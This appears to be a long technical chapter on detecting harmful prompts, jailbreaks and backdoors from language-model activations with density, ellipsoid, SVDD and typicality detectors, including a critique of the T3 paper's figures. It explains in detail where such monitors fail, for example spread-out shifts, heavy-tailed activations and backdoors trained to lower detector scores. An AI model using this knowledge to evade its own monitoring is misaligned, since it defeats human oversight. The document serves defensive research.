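Suppose a mixture of two Gaussians is fitted to four examples at 1, 3, 7 and 9, starting with equal weights, means of 3 and 7, and variances of 4. The left component's responsibilities for the four examples are 0.98, 0.88, 0.12 and 0.02. Averaging the examples, weighted by these responsibilities, moves the component's mean from 3 to 2.3, and its variance falls to 2.8. After more rounds, the two means settle at 2 and 8 and the variances at 1. The density at 5, where a single Gaussian fitted to the same examples would peak, is then 1/27 of the density at each example.

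No round can make the fit worse, but the result depends on the starting guess, so builders usually try several. A component can also shrink onto one example, where its density grows without limit. Software prevents this by adding a small constant to the variances.

### Letting a network reshape the space

A normalising flow, the method that did poorly as a density score in EleutherAI's tests on quirky models, uses an invertible network g. Training adjusts g until the examples' values of g(x) look like draws from a standard Gaussian. The density of x is then

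p(x) = N(g(x); 0, I) × |det ∂g/∂x|

The determinant measures how much g stretches or squeezes volume near x. Flow designers choose layers for which it is cheap to compute.

Deep SVDD, which Lukas Ruff and colleagues proposed in 2018, drops the requirement that the network be invertible. It trains a network g to bring the benign examples close to a fixed centre c:

minimise (1/n) ∑ᵢ ‖g(xᵢ) − c‖² + a penalty on large weights

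A new activation's score is its distance from c after it passes through g. Ideally, the network learns what benign examples have in common, so that attacks land further from c.

The objective does not reward the network for mapping attacks away from the centre. If the network's last layer computes Wv + b, training can set W to zero and b to the centre, c. Every input then maps to c, so the loss on the examples is zero and an attack gets the same score as a harmless request. The usual precautions against this collapse are to leave out the constants b, fix a nonzero centre before training, and avoid neurons whose output levels off at a maximum.

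These precautions may not be enough for activations. A coordinate with nearly the same value in every example can replace the missing constant. With 200 linearly independent examples and 4,096 coordinates, even a single layer without constants can map every example exactly to c. New benign activations would then map to other points, and the training distances would all be zero, so they could not be used to set the threshold.

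### When dangerous inputs don't look rare

Density detectors rely on the assumption that dangerous inputs fall where benign ones are rare. Early work on image models suggests that this assumption can fail. Density models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, did not mark photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar, and often gave them higher densities than the training pictures.

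One explanation was that the models estimated the density badly. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem would remain with an exact density, because density, like volume, depends on the coordinates. If an invertible function f changes the coordinates, the new density at f(x) is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together. Suppose a benign activation x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The table compares two activations in three coordinate systems that carry the same information.

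| Coordinate | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 | Rarer activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | neither |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | 0.9 |

Le Lan and Dinh show that this works in general. Under weak assumptions, every distribution has a change of coordinates that makes it uniform, so that no point is rarer than another. Other changes can give each point almost any density, even by altering a single coordinate. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that whoever builds a detector should state what makes an input anomalous, since density alone can't determine it. Schölkopf and colleagues had already noted that changing the coordinates changes density values but not the probability of falling in a given region.

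Density detectors may still work on activations despite this objection. Later layers compute directly with the residual stream's coordinates, so those coordinates aren't arbitrary, and closeness in them may well reflect similar meaning. That hypothesis needs to be tested on attacks. A builder with examples of both classes can avoid the issue by using the ratio of the dangerous density to the benign one, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same determinant, which cancels.

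A common reply to the image failures is that detectors should look for typical inputs instead of high-density ones. The two differ greatly in high dimensions. A standard Gaussian with 5,120 coordinates has its highest density at the centre, but its samples lie about 71.6 from the centre, give or take 0.7, so a point at the centre is extremely atypical.

A typicality test flags an input whose log-density is far from the average in either direction:

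|log p(x) + H| > ε

where H, the entropy, is the average of −log p(x) over benign inputs. Applied to an ellipsoid detector, the test would flag activations that are too close to the mean as well as those too far away. It can catch the high-density outliers that defeat an ordinary threshold. Yet it still depends on the coordinates, and in the uniform case above every input passes, because every log-density is zero. An attack at the usual distance from the mean also passes, whatever its direction.

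### *Trust the Typical*

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built T3, which uses typicality to detect harmful prompts, in *Trust the Typical*. T3 converts the text of each prompt into three vectors of length 1, using a separate encoder for each (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2). Because it does not use the monitored model's activations, its results are relevant to the geometry of one-class boundaries but don't show how well such boundaries work inside a language model.

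For each encoder, T3 compares the new prompt with a reference set of safe prompts. It draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the set. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in the batch under test. Four statistics follow:

- precision is 1 if the new prompt lies in at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise;
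- density counts the reference balls that contain the new prompt, divided by k times the number of reference prompts;
- recall is the share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's own ball;
- coverage is 1 if that ball contains any reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.

Three encoders give 12 numbers. Ganguly and colleagues fitted either a one-class SVM or a Gaussian mixture to these numbers, using about 40,000 safe prompts from public instruction collections and no harmful ones. They report false positive rates at 95% recall, in percent:

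| Test set | T3 with one-class SVM | T3 with Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| HatEval (hate speech) | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16.7 | 18.1 |
| CivilComments | 17.2 | 20.8 |
| HASOC (hate speech) | 18.6 | 20.2 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 17.3 | 15.8 |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| HarmBench | 58.5 | 67.0 |
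| MaliciousInstruct | 68.0 | 59.0 |
| XSTest | 87.6 | 81.4 |
| BeaverTails | 87.6 | 78.5 |
| OR-Bench (safe prompts that look risky) | 25.2 | 22.2 |

On the six toxicity sets, specialised safety models mostly did far worse. DuoGuard, for example, had a rate of 75.2% on OffensEval. On OR-Bench, however, the safety model Llama Guard had the best figure, 14.8%.

These figures appear to be the share of harmful prompts that got through when the detector accepted 95% of safe ones, a common convention in research on unfamiliar inputs. The paper instead defines them as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but the reported rates don't fit the number of safe prompts. The OR-Bench test used 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. The mixture's exact figure, 22.17%, is 133 out of 600, and no whole number out of 1,500 rounds to it. Another test used 46 jailbreaks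 disguised as students' questions and 250 safe prompts. Its reported rate, 4.35%, is 2 out of 46, and no whole number out of 250 rounds to it. If the figures do follow the common convention, T3 misses 2% of OffensEval and 59% to 67% of HarmBench while flagging one safe prompt in 20.

T3's strong reported results on cyber misuse, with rates of 2.7% and 6.2% on a set of harmful security prompts, come from a test whose safe prompts were taken from the general instruction collections. A detector that flagged every mention of hacking would score just as well on this test but be useless to defenders. OR-Bench is closer to the hard case, where safe prompts resemble harmful ones, but the group fitted T3 to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. Every method was close to chance in a test on pairs of better and worse chatbot replies, where even the safe examples contained toxic language.

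Much of T3's performance also depends on the other prompts in the batch. In a test on four datasets, the rates were 21% to 35% with only precision and density, which compare the prompt with the reference set alone. Adding recall and coverage lowered them to 2% or less. Recall and coverage work well when a batch contains many harmful prompts, because the harmful prompts are one another's neighbours and their balls are too small to reach the safe reference set.

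When a batch contains one attack and the rest of its prompts are benign, those benign prompts and the reference prompts come from the same distribution, so either kind is equally likely to be closest to the attack. The attack's recall and coverage therefore behave exactly as a benign prompt's would, wherever the attack lies. In real traffic, where attacks are rare, T3 may perform more like the version without recall and coverage.

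Simpler scores on the Qwen encoder's vectors did badly, sometimes worse than chance. On AdvBench, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.42. Harmful requests tended to lie closer to the centre of the safe prompts than safe prompts did, which is the problem described in the density objection. Ganguly and colleagues also tried replacing T3's balls with ellipsoids fitted to each prompt's neighbours, but the ellipsoids became so elongated that performance fell towards chance.

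The group measured the overhead by building T3 into vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and checking the output about every 20 tokens. Generation took 1.5% longer for 500 prompts and 6.0% longer for 5,000. The monitored model was OPT-125M, and the Qwen encoder alone has nearly five times as many parameters. The group chose a small model because it generates quickly, which makes it harder for the detector to keep up, but a large model might leave less idle time on the processor for T3 to use. The test also used a reference set of 1,000 prompts instead of 40,000.

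### Cost per query and memory

The figures below assume 40,000 benign examples with 5,120 coordinates each, and count the work of scoring one activation.

| Method | Numbers stored | Multiplications per activation |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis ellipsoid | 13 million | 13 million |
| One-class SVM or SVDD, 2,000 support vectors | 10 million | 10 million |
| Kernel density estimate | 205 million | 205 million |
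| Nearest neighbour, exact search | 205 million | 205 million |
| Gaussian mixture, 10 full covariance matrices | 131 million | 131 million |
| Gaussian mixture, 10 diagonal matrices | 0.1 million | 0.1 million |
| Deep SVDD, one layer with 128 outputs | 0.7 million | 0.7 million |

The 2,000 support vectors are the minimum for ν = 0.05, and a narrow bandwidth can require many more. SVDD's formula also contains ‖a‖², which involves every pair of support vectors, but Chang and colleagues note that it is the same for every query, so the detector can store it. A flow takes as much computation as its network, which has to output as many coordinates as it reads. For T3, the neighbour search is a small part of the computation, because each check runs three encoders over the text.

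None of the methods in the table needs much computation or memory compared with the model it monitors. A model with 23 billion active parameters does roughly 23 billion multiplications per token, and even an exact nearest-neighbour search at every token adds only about 1% to that. The examples stored for the search take up 0.8 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Fitting can be more demanding, since the SVM's kernel matrix for 40,000 examples has 1.6 billion entries, but the builder has to refit only when the examples change.

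## High dimension

Kernel, neighbour and ellipsoid detectors need little compute to run on thousands of coordinates, but they can be much less accurate in so many dimensions. If an attack changes an activation in only a few directions, ordinary variation in the others can hide the change.

### The thin shell

Suppose the benign activations are Gaussian and the builder has whitened them. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the sum of d independent squared coordinates. Each square has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). With 4,096 coordinates, the mean is 4,096 and the standard deviation is about 90.5.

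The distance is then about 64, give or take 0.7. About 98% of benign activations lie in a thin shell between 62.4 and 65.6 from the mean, and the chance of one lying within 32 is less than 1 in 10⁵⁶⁵. The density is highest at the mean, but the space near the mean has almost no volume compared with the shell.

The lengths of real activations also vary little. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured residual-stream vectors in seven models and found that the standard deviation of their lengths was 2.3% to 3.6% of the average, roughly two to three times what independent Gaussian coordinates would give. However, these lengths were measured from zero rather than from the mean, so a large component shared by every input would make them similar in any number of dimensions. Ganguly and colleagues measured distances from the mean and found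 a shell in 10,000 text embeddings.

### A shift of five standard deviations

Suppose one kind of dangerous use leaves the covariance unchanged but moves the mean by 5 standard deviations in a direction the builder doesn't know. The operator accepts a false positive rate of 1%.

If the direction were known, a probe could easily separate dangerous activations from benign ones. Along that direction, benign activations have a mean of 0 and dangerous ones a mean of 5, both with a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the benign activations and 99.6% of the dangerous ones.

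For an ellipsoid in all 4,096 dimensions, the shift raises the average squared distance by 5² = 25, from 4,096 to 4,121. The threshold has to be about 4,310 to keep false positives at 1%, so the ellipsoid catches only 2% of the attacks. In 20 dimensions that include the shift, the average squared distance rises from 20 to 45 and the threshold is 37.6, so the ellipsoid catches 72%.

A box has to keep 99% of benign activations inside all 4,096 intervals. Each interval can therefore exclude only about 2.5 in a million benign activations, which puts its ends at −4.71 and 4.71. If the whole shift falls on one coordinate, that coordinate leaves its interval in 61% of attacks, and other coordinates leave theirs by chance often enough to raise recall to 62%. If the shift is spread equally over all the coordinates, each moves by only 5/64, or 0.08, and the box catches almost nothing.

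| Detector | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Probe that knows the direction | 99.6% |
| Ellipsoid, right 20 dimensions | 72% |
| Ellipsoid, right 100 dimensions | 26% |
| Ellipsoid, right 1,000 dimensions | 4% |
| Ellipsoid, all 4,096 dimensions | 2% |
| Box, 4,096 dimensions, shift on one coordinate | 62% |
| Box, 4,096 dimensions, shift spread over all | 1.1% |

### Sums and maxima

An ellipsoidal detector sums squared deviations, so in whitened coordinates its detection rate depends only on the length of the shift. In 4,096 dimensions, it catches half of the attacks when the shift is about 14.6 standard deviations long. This length grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of dimensions.

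A box responds only to the largest deviation on any single coordinate. It catches half of the attacks when one coordinate shifts by the interval's half-width. That half-width grows slowly with dimension, from 3.5 standard deviations in 20 dimensions to 4.7 in 4,096. Small shifts on many coordinates barely raise the box's detection rate. The next table compares the two in 4,096 dimensions for a total shift of 15 standard deviations, again with 1% false positives.

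| Coordinates sharing the shift | Shift on each | Ellipsoid recall | Box recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 4.7 | 55% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 55% | 7% |
| 4,096 | 0.23 | 55% | 1.7% |

Sums of squares therefore suit shifts spread over many coordinates, and maxima suit concentrated ones. A builder who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect can run both tests, each with a false positive rate of 0.5%. This reduces each test's recall fairly little. The ellipsoid's recall falls from 55% to 45% for the spread-out shift of 15, and the box's recall falls from 62% to about 56% for the shift of 5 on one coordinate.

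Whether a shift is concentrated depends on the axes used to measure it. An attack that moves thousands of raw coordinates slightly might make a single SAE feature fire strongly, and a box drawn on SAE features would then be much more likely to catch it than one drawn on raw coordinates.

### Near and far neighbours

Distances between activations also become similar. In the whitened Gaussian example, two benign activations are about 90.5 apart. If the detector stores 40,000 benign examples, the nearest to a typical new activation is about 87 away and the farthest about 94. In two dimensions, the farthest would be several hundred times as far away as the nearest.

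Relative contrast measures this as the gap between the farthest and nearest distances, divided by the nearest. Here it is only 0.08. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026), which concerns document search, warns that when relative contrast falls close to zero, small amounts of noise can change which item a search returns. *High-dimensional p-norms* (2013) shows that the gap itself need not disappear. In the Gaussian example, the gap stays at about 7 however many dimensions are added, while the distances keep growing.

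This makes a kernel's bandwidth hard to choose. With h = 1, the similarity between two typical benign activations is e⁻⁴⁰⁹⁶, which a computer rounds to zero, so each stored example counts as similar only to activations very close to it. With h = 64, the similarity is 0.40 to the nearest example and 0.34 to the farthest. The average similarity then depends almost entirely on the new activation's distance from the mean, so the kernel detector works much like an ellipsoid but takes more computation.

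Nearest-neighbour distance detects the shift of 5 no better than the ellipsoid does, because the signal and noise are the same for both. The shift adds 25 to the average squared distance from the stored examples, but that average already has a standard deviation of about 90 among benign activations.

Nearest neighbours can still be useful when relative contrast is low, because a detector needs the gap between distances to be large compared with the noise, not with the distances themselves. Suppose the stored examples form two groups whose means are 30 standard deviations apart. An activation is then about 90.5 from a typical member of its own group and 95.4 from one of the other, a difference of 5%. Yet the nearest neighbour almost always comes from the right group. In the simulations in *The Curse Revisited* (2021), relative contrast approached zero in every case, but the nearest neighbour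 was still very likely to be correct when the true distances grew fast enough with dimension. *The Exploitation of Distance Distributions for Clustering* (2021) likewise makes an exception to the usual warning when the distribution of distances has several peaks.

### How many dimensions activations use

Before whitening, activations vary far more in some directions than in others. If the variances along the principal components are λ₁, …, λ_d, the participation ratio is

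PR = (∑ᵢ λᵢ)² / ∑ᵢ λᵢ²

The participation ratio (PR) equals d when all directions vary equally and 1 when one direction has all the variance. For Gaussian activations, the standard deviation of the squared Euclidean distance from the mean is √(2/PR) times its average. With a participation ratio of 20, the standard deviation is 32% of the average, so the activations do not lie in a thin shell, even with thousands of coordinates. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) notes that distances concentrate more slowly when coordinates depend on one another. But whitening gives every direction the same variance, which raises the participation ratio to d. This is the drawback of using an ellipsoid, which makes small shifts in low-variance directions count.

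In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) measured the spread of variance in six models. Quemy also projected the final layer's activations onto fewer and fewer dimensions to find how many the model needs to keep its perplexity, a standard measure of next-token prediction error, within 5% of the original.

| Model | Coordinates | Participation ratio | Components for 90% of variance | Share of dimensions needed for prediction |
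|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1.4 | 2 | 83% |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 1.17 | 1 | 75% |
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 113 | 309 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 23 | 335 | 86% |
| Qwen3 | 1,024 | 31 | 456 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 19 | 723 | 71% |

Qwen2.5-7B's activations therefore have 19 or 723 or about 2,500 dimensions, depending on the measure, and the number also varies by layer. At the model's middle layer, one direction accounts for over 99% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 1.02. A builder who keeps enough components to cover 90% of the variance at that layer would keep only one.

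Other measurements also show much of the variance concentrated in a few directions. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 components accounted for 40% to 90% of the variance in six models with roughly 5,000 coordinates.

A wider residual stream doesn't seem to spread the variance over more directions. Guda removed the direction of the predicted token and the dozen or so directions in which prompts differed most, then measured the remaining variance in ten models. Its participation ratio was 36 for Llama 70B, which has 8,192 coordinates, and 65 for GPT-OSS 120B, which has 2,880. These figures come from 14 questions, each in 16 wordings. Varied public traffic would probably give higher ones, because the participation ratio of the leading directions rose from about 4 to 14 on open-ended prompts.

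Detector builders often use activations from the middle layers, which may need more dimensions to describe than those from other layers. Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, counted the principal components needed to reconstruct activations inside each layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately. In 76% of 58 models, the middle third of the layers needed more components, relative to their width, than the outer layers. The vectors these networks add to the residual stream followed the same pattern in all six models where Kim checked them.

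### Which directions to keep

The usual remedy for high dimension is to keep only the leading principal components. *SALLIE* (2026), which detects jailbreaks and prompt injections, optionally does this at each layer before finding the nearest labelled examples.

In the example, keeping 20 directions beats using the full ellipsoid once those directions contain about 6% of the squared shift. Twenty directions chosen at random contain only about 0.5% of it on average, and recall is then 1.1%. If the shift lies entirely in the discarded directions, recall equals the false positive rate.

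One argument against relying on high-variance directions is that a shift of a given size is harder to detect along them. If an attack moves an activation by one unit, the shift is 0.1 standard deviations in a direction with a standard deviation of 10, but 5 standard deviations in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.2.

Experiments on images support this argument. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) examined a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. A classifier using only the first nine principal components was 94.1% accurate, the same as one using all 512. A classifier using only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate. Unfamiliar and manipulated pictures varied more than ordinary ones even along the low-variance components, so these components helped detect anomalies despite being nearly useless for classification.

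Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, reached a similar conclusion for photographs of defective products. Low-variance components were crucial for finding defects. Keeping only the high-variance components lowered the false positive rate but made detection worse.

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) provides the best evidence for high-variance directions. Its detector finds the first principal component of activations from 200 safe prompts, then flags new activations whose angle to that component is unusually large or small. On six versions of two small Qwen models, it separated harmful requests from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.937 to 0.964. Adding more components made detection worse at every layer, as expected from the example if the first component already contains most of the shift.

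That result is weaker at a strict threshold. The reported precision implies that catching 90% of the harmful requests meant flagging 7% to 13% of the ordinary ones. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, whose prompts are mostly short commands with similar wording. This may explain why their angles varied so little, and the detector may be responding partly to style. However, it perfectly separated the harmful requests from safe prompts written to sound dangerous.

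A component's variance, whether high or low, may be a poor guide to its usefulness for detection. *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection* (2023) found no connection between a component's variance and its usefulness for finding anomalies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that principal components did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts in recent benchmarks.

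Variance is also an unreliable guide to what a model computes. When Quemy shifted GPT-2's final activations by equal amounts, shifts along the eight highest-variance directions changed the output about a fifth as much as shifts in random directions. In the final layers of Pythia and Qwen, however, the high-variance directions roughly matched those that matter for prediction. Guda found that the direction of the predicted token lay at 84 to 87 degrees to the main axes of variation, but a random direction in thousands of dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular to a few given axes.

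Neighbour rules may also work poorly in low-variance directions. After Guda removed the leading directions from the residual stream, prompts from the same group were usually less alike than prompts from different groups.

### Layerwise convergence fingerprints

Min and colleagues make the low-variance argument for language models. They argue that attacks are easiest to see in low-variance coordinates, because ordinary processing barely changes those coordinates. Their detector, layerwise convergence fingerprinting, applies a diagonal Mahalanobis distance to the change in the activation from each layer to the next. This distance divides each coordinate's deviation by its standard deviation, so small shifts in low-variance coordinates count as much as large shifts in high-variance ones.

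A diagonal distance ignores correlation, so it finds low-variance coordinates but misses low-variance directions that combine coordinates, such as the one across the cigar. On the defective products, Rippel and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.851 with a diagonal distance and 0.967 with the full covariance matrix, using the same layer of the same network.

Each layer's score is also a sum over thousands of coordinates. If the coordinates were independent, a shift of 5 in one of them would raise the score by only about 0.28 standard deviations. The attacks that the detector catches must therefore move activations much further, or move them at many layers.

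The second stage combines the scores from all layers. It caught every prompt injection written as ordinary text, on all four models and in both an email assistant and a coding assistant. When the injected text was code and the assistant was already working with code, it caught 43% on Llama-3-8B and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. For jailbreaks, detection ranged from 92% to 100% for prompts that tell the model to play an unrestricted AI, and from 62% to 100% for gentler role-play. False positive rates in these tests were 13% to 22%, so the results don't show how much the detector would catch at a 1% false positive rate.

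Min and colleagues also compared the combined score with a detector that reads a single layer near the end of the model. On one Qwen2.5-7B backdoor, whose signal peaked in the middle layers, the single-layer detector missed 70% of attacks and the combined score missed none. On one Qwen2.5-14B backdoor with a strong late signal, the single-layer detector missed 2% and the combined score missed 10%. This is the same trade-off as between sums and maxima, but across layers instead of coordinates.

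An attacker who controls the model's training can deliberately lower the detector's score. When researchers trained backdoors in Llama-3-8B to do this, 76.5% of one kind of attack got past the detector at the strongest setting, compared with 4% and 16.5% for two other kinds.

The main experiments show that the whole detector responds to many attacks, but they don't compare quiet coordinates with noisy ones, so they don't show that the quiet coordinates are the reason.

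### Testing where the shift lies

A builder with labelled attacks can check this directly. First, compute the principal components uᵢ and their variances λᵢ from benign activations. Then find the average difference Δ between the attacks and harmless requests on similar subjects, such as exploits that defenders asked for. Component i contributes

(uᵢᵀΔ)²/λᵢ

to the squared shift. If the first 20 components contribute most of the total, keeping only those is a good choice. If the total keeps rising through the last thousand, reducing the dimension in the usual way throws away much of the evidence. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, uses a related ratio, which is below one when activations barely vary along a harm-related direction.

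A large shift along low-variance directions isn't enough to identify dangerous use, because unfamiliar harmless requests may shift activations along the same directions. A fair test would compare recall at a 1% false positive rate using equal numbers of high-variance, low-variance and random directions, with new harmless topics among the benign test cases. Low-variance directions are at a disadvantage in this test because a small sample underestimates their variances most.

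The answer may also depend on the benign examples. Adding thousands of defenders' conversations would raise the variance along directions related to hacking, so the same attack would be fewer standard deviations from the benign mean.

Anyone who can run this test can also fit a probe. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), 100 labelled examples per class were enough to find a direction that separated harmful from benign requests in each of 12 models. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) found that probes for different kinds of harm pointed in nearly the same direction at almost every layer. A builder could therefore add such a direction to the ones the ellipsoid keeps, hoping that new kinds of attack also shift activations along it.

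The best direction depends on how the activations are pooled. *Harmful Intent* found that, at the same layer, the direction fitted to last-token activations was nearly orthogonal to the one fitted to maxima over all tokens. An ellipsoid that uses one kind of activation may gain nothing from a direction fitted to the other.

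## Heavy-tailed activations

The recall figures in the last section assumed that benign activations are Gaussian. Real activations are heavy-tailed, meaning that they include some values far larger than a Gaussian with the same variance would produce. About one value in 500 million lies six or more standard deviations from the mean under a Gaussian, compared with about one in 1,700 under the heavy-tailed distribution used as an example below.

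Kurtosis is the usual measure of tail weight. To compute it, we divide each value's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, raise the result to the fourth power and take the average. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and many papers subtract 3 and report the excess kurtosis. Rare, extreme values dominate the average. If 10,000 values are split evenly between −1 and 1, the kurtosis is 1, but replacing one of them with 100 raises it to about 2,500.

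Large values cause trouble for a detector when they appear in only some of the activations it compares. A coordinate that equals 400 in every activation is not in a tail, and subtracting the mean reduces it to zero.

### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel first noticed coordinates with extremely large values in GPT-2 in 2021, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026). Researchers now call the most extreme values massive activations. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) counts a value as massive if it is at least 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer.

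*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces very large activations through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add huge values to a few coordinates of a few tokens. The residual stream carries these values through the middle of the model, and late blocks cancel them by adding nearly equal values of the opposite sign. The huge values therefore most affect the middle layers, where builders often place detectors.

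Massive activations occur mostly at the first token of the input and at delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. When the group put each vocabulary item in first position, over 98% produced massive activations in every model tested. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks apply the same transformation to it in every prompt. This transformation points the token's activation vector in a direction that a later feed-forward block amplifies enormously.

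A detector that reads only the last token of a prompt may never encounter these extreme values, but one that scores every token will. Suppose a coordinate equals 400 in one activation out of 100 and otherwise varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Its overall standard deviation is then about 40, so an attack that shifts the coordinate by 10 moves it only a quarter of a standard deviation. Excluding the first token loses no information about the rest of the request, because that token's activation can't contain any. Excluding delimiters is riskier, because their activations can contain relevant information about the text before them.

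Outlier dimensions are coordinates with extreme values on most inputs. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) recorded the last layer's activations in eight models on 50,000 text fragments. It defined a value as extreme if it was in the top 1% by magnitude, and a coordinate as an outlier if its median value was extreme. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers among several thousand coordinates, and their values averaged at least eight standard deviations above the mean magnitude. Most of them were not outliers in earlier layers. Because these coordinates are large on most inputs, subtracting the mean removes much of their effect on an ellipsoid.

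### Measurements on current models

Many recent models alternate full-attention layers, in which a token can draw directly on every earlier token, with layers that use less compute by keeping a running summary of those tokens. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, measured 12 such models with up to 397 billion parameters. For each input, they found the token that received the most attention, usually called the attention sink, and recorded its largest coordinate in the layers between full-attention layers. They compared this value with that of an ordinary token near position 8. They averaged the figures over five kinds of text, including code and mathematics.

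| Model | Attention sink | Ordinary token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B Instruct | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 23.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi Linear 48B-A3B Instruct | 50.6 | 21.0 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 244.6 | 20.8 |
| Nemotron-H-56B | 342.8 | 130.6 |

The values usually peak just before a full-attention layer, so moving a detector by one layer can change how extreme its inputs are.

Model design strongly affects the size of these values. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model whose largest activation was 3,818. Adding a second normalisation step at the end of each block reduced the maximum to 520 without making predictions worse. Gates on the attention output almost eliminated the spikes in their model, but similar gates only shrank them in Su and colleagues' hybrid models. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate protected channel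 for their answers, and the same kind of outlier reappeared inside it, on a fixed coordinate at the first token.

Published figures for the same model can also differ. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activation values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, where Sun and colleagues found massive activations. The two groups may have measured activations at different tokens. In models with large middle-layer values, one or two principal components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers. Massive activations may therefore explain why Quemy found a single direction with over 99% of the variance at the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

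### The rest of the distribution

Apart from these extremes, activations may be closer to Gaussian. *Expected Attention* (2025) found that the vectors entering feed-forward blocks were roughly Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers.

An older survey, *Learning from Students* (Dotzel, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found that a Student's t distribution fitted activation values better than a Gaussian in nearly all of the networks it profiled. A t distribution with fewer degrees of freedom has heavier tails. The degrees of freedom for activations averaged 3.0 in LLaMA2-7B and 4.5 in BLOOM-7B, and the paper chose 5 as typical of weights and activations together. But values pooled from many coordinates can look heavy-tailed even when each coordinate is Gaussian, because some coordinates vary much more than others. A detector that whitens its inputs would remove that kind of tail.

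For an ellipsoid, it matters more whether some benign activations lie far from the mean in many directions at once. Vector lengths indicate this roughly, but there is little evidence for language models. Guda found that lengths varied by only 2% to 4%, which suggests that such activations are rare, but the measurements covered few prompts and took length from zero rather than from the mean. Lengths also differ between tokens. In most models, massive activations make the first token's vector much longer than the others, while *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found a similar gap in Gemma 7B because the other tokens' vectors become shorter.

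### What a heavy tail does to an ellipsoid

The multivariate t distribution shows how much damage a heavy tail can do. To draw from it, as *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (2024) describes, we take a Gaussian vector and divide all its coordinates by the same random number. When that number is small, the whole activation lands far from the mean. With 5 degrees of freedom, and after rescaling to give every coordinate a variance of 1, the squared distance from the mean is

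D² = 3Q/W

where Q is the sum of d squared standard Gaussian values, one per coordinate, and W is a separate sum of five.

With 100 coordinates, a threshold of 135.8 on the squared distance flags 1% of benign Gaussian activations. For the t distribution, Q is still close to 100, so an activation exceeds this threshold whenever W falls below about 2.2. That happens 18% of the time, even though the two distributions have the same mean and covariance matrix. The false positive rate is 28% with 4,096 coordinates and approaches 30% as the number of coordinates grows.

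The operator can restore a 1% false positive rate by raising the threshold to about 548, which doubles the radius of the ellipsoid. The table compares the two distributions, each with its threshold set to give that rate. As before, an attack shifts the mean and leaves the spread unchanged.

| 100 coordinates, 1% false positives | Gaussian | t, 5 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the ellipsoid | 11.7 | 23.4 |
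| Recall for a shift of 5 standard deviations | 26% | 1.1% |
| Recall for a shift of 10 standard deviations | 99.8% | 1.6% |
| Shift caught half the time | 6.0 | about 22 |

A heavy tail therefore causes false positives at first, and then misses once the operator corrects the threshold. Unlike the false positives, which appear on the first day of use, the misses go unnoticed unless someone tests the detector with attacks.

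Five degrees of freedom may overstate how heavy the tails are for some models. In this example, the standard deviation of the distance from the mean is more than 40% of the average distance, compared with about 7% for 100 Gaussian coordinates. A builder can check a model by computing the same ratio from held-out benign activations after whitening.

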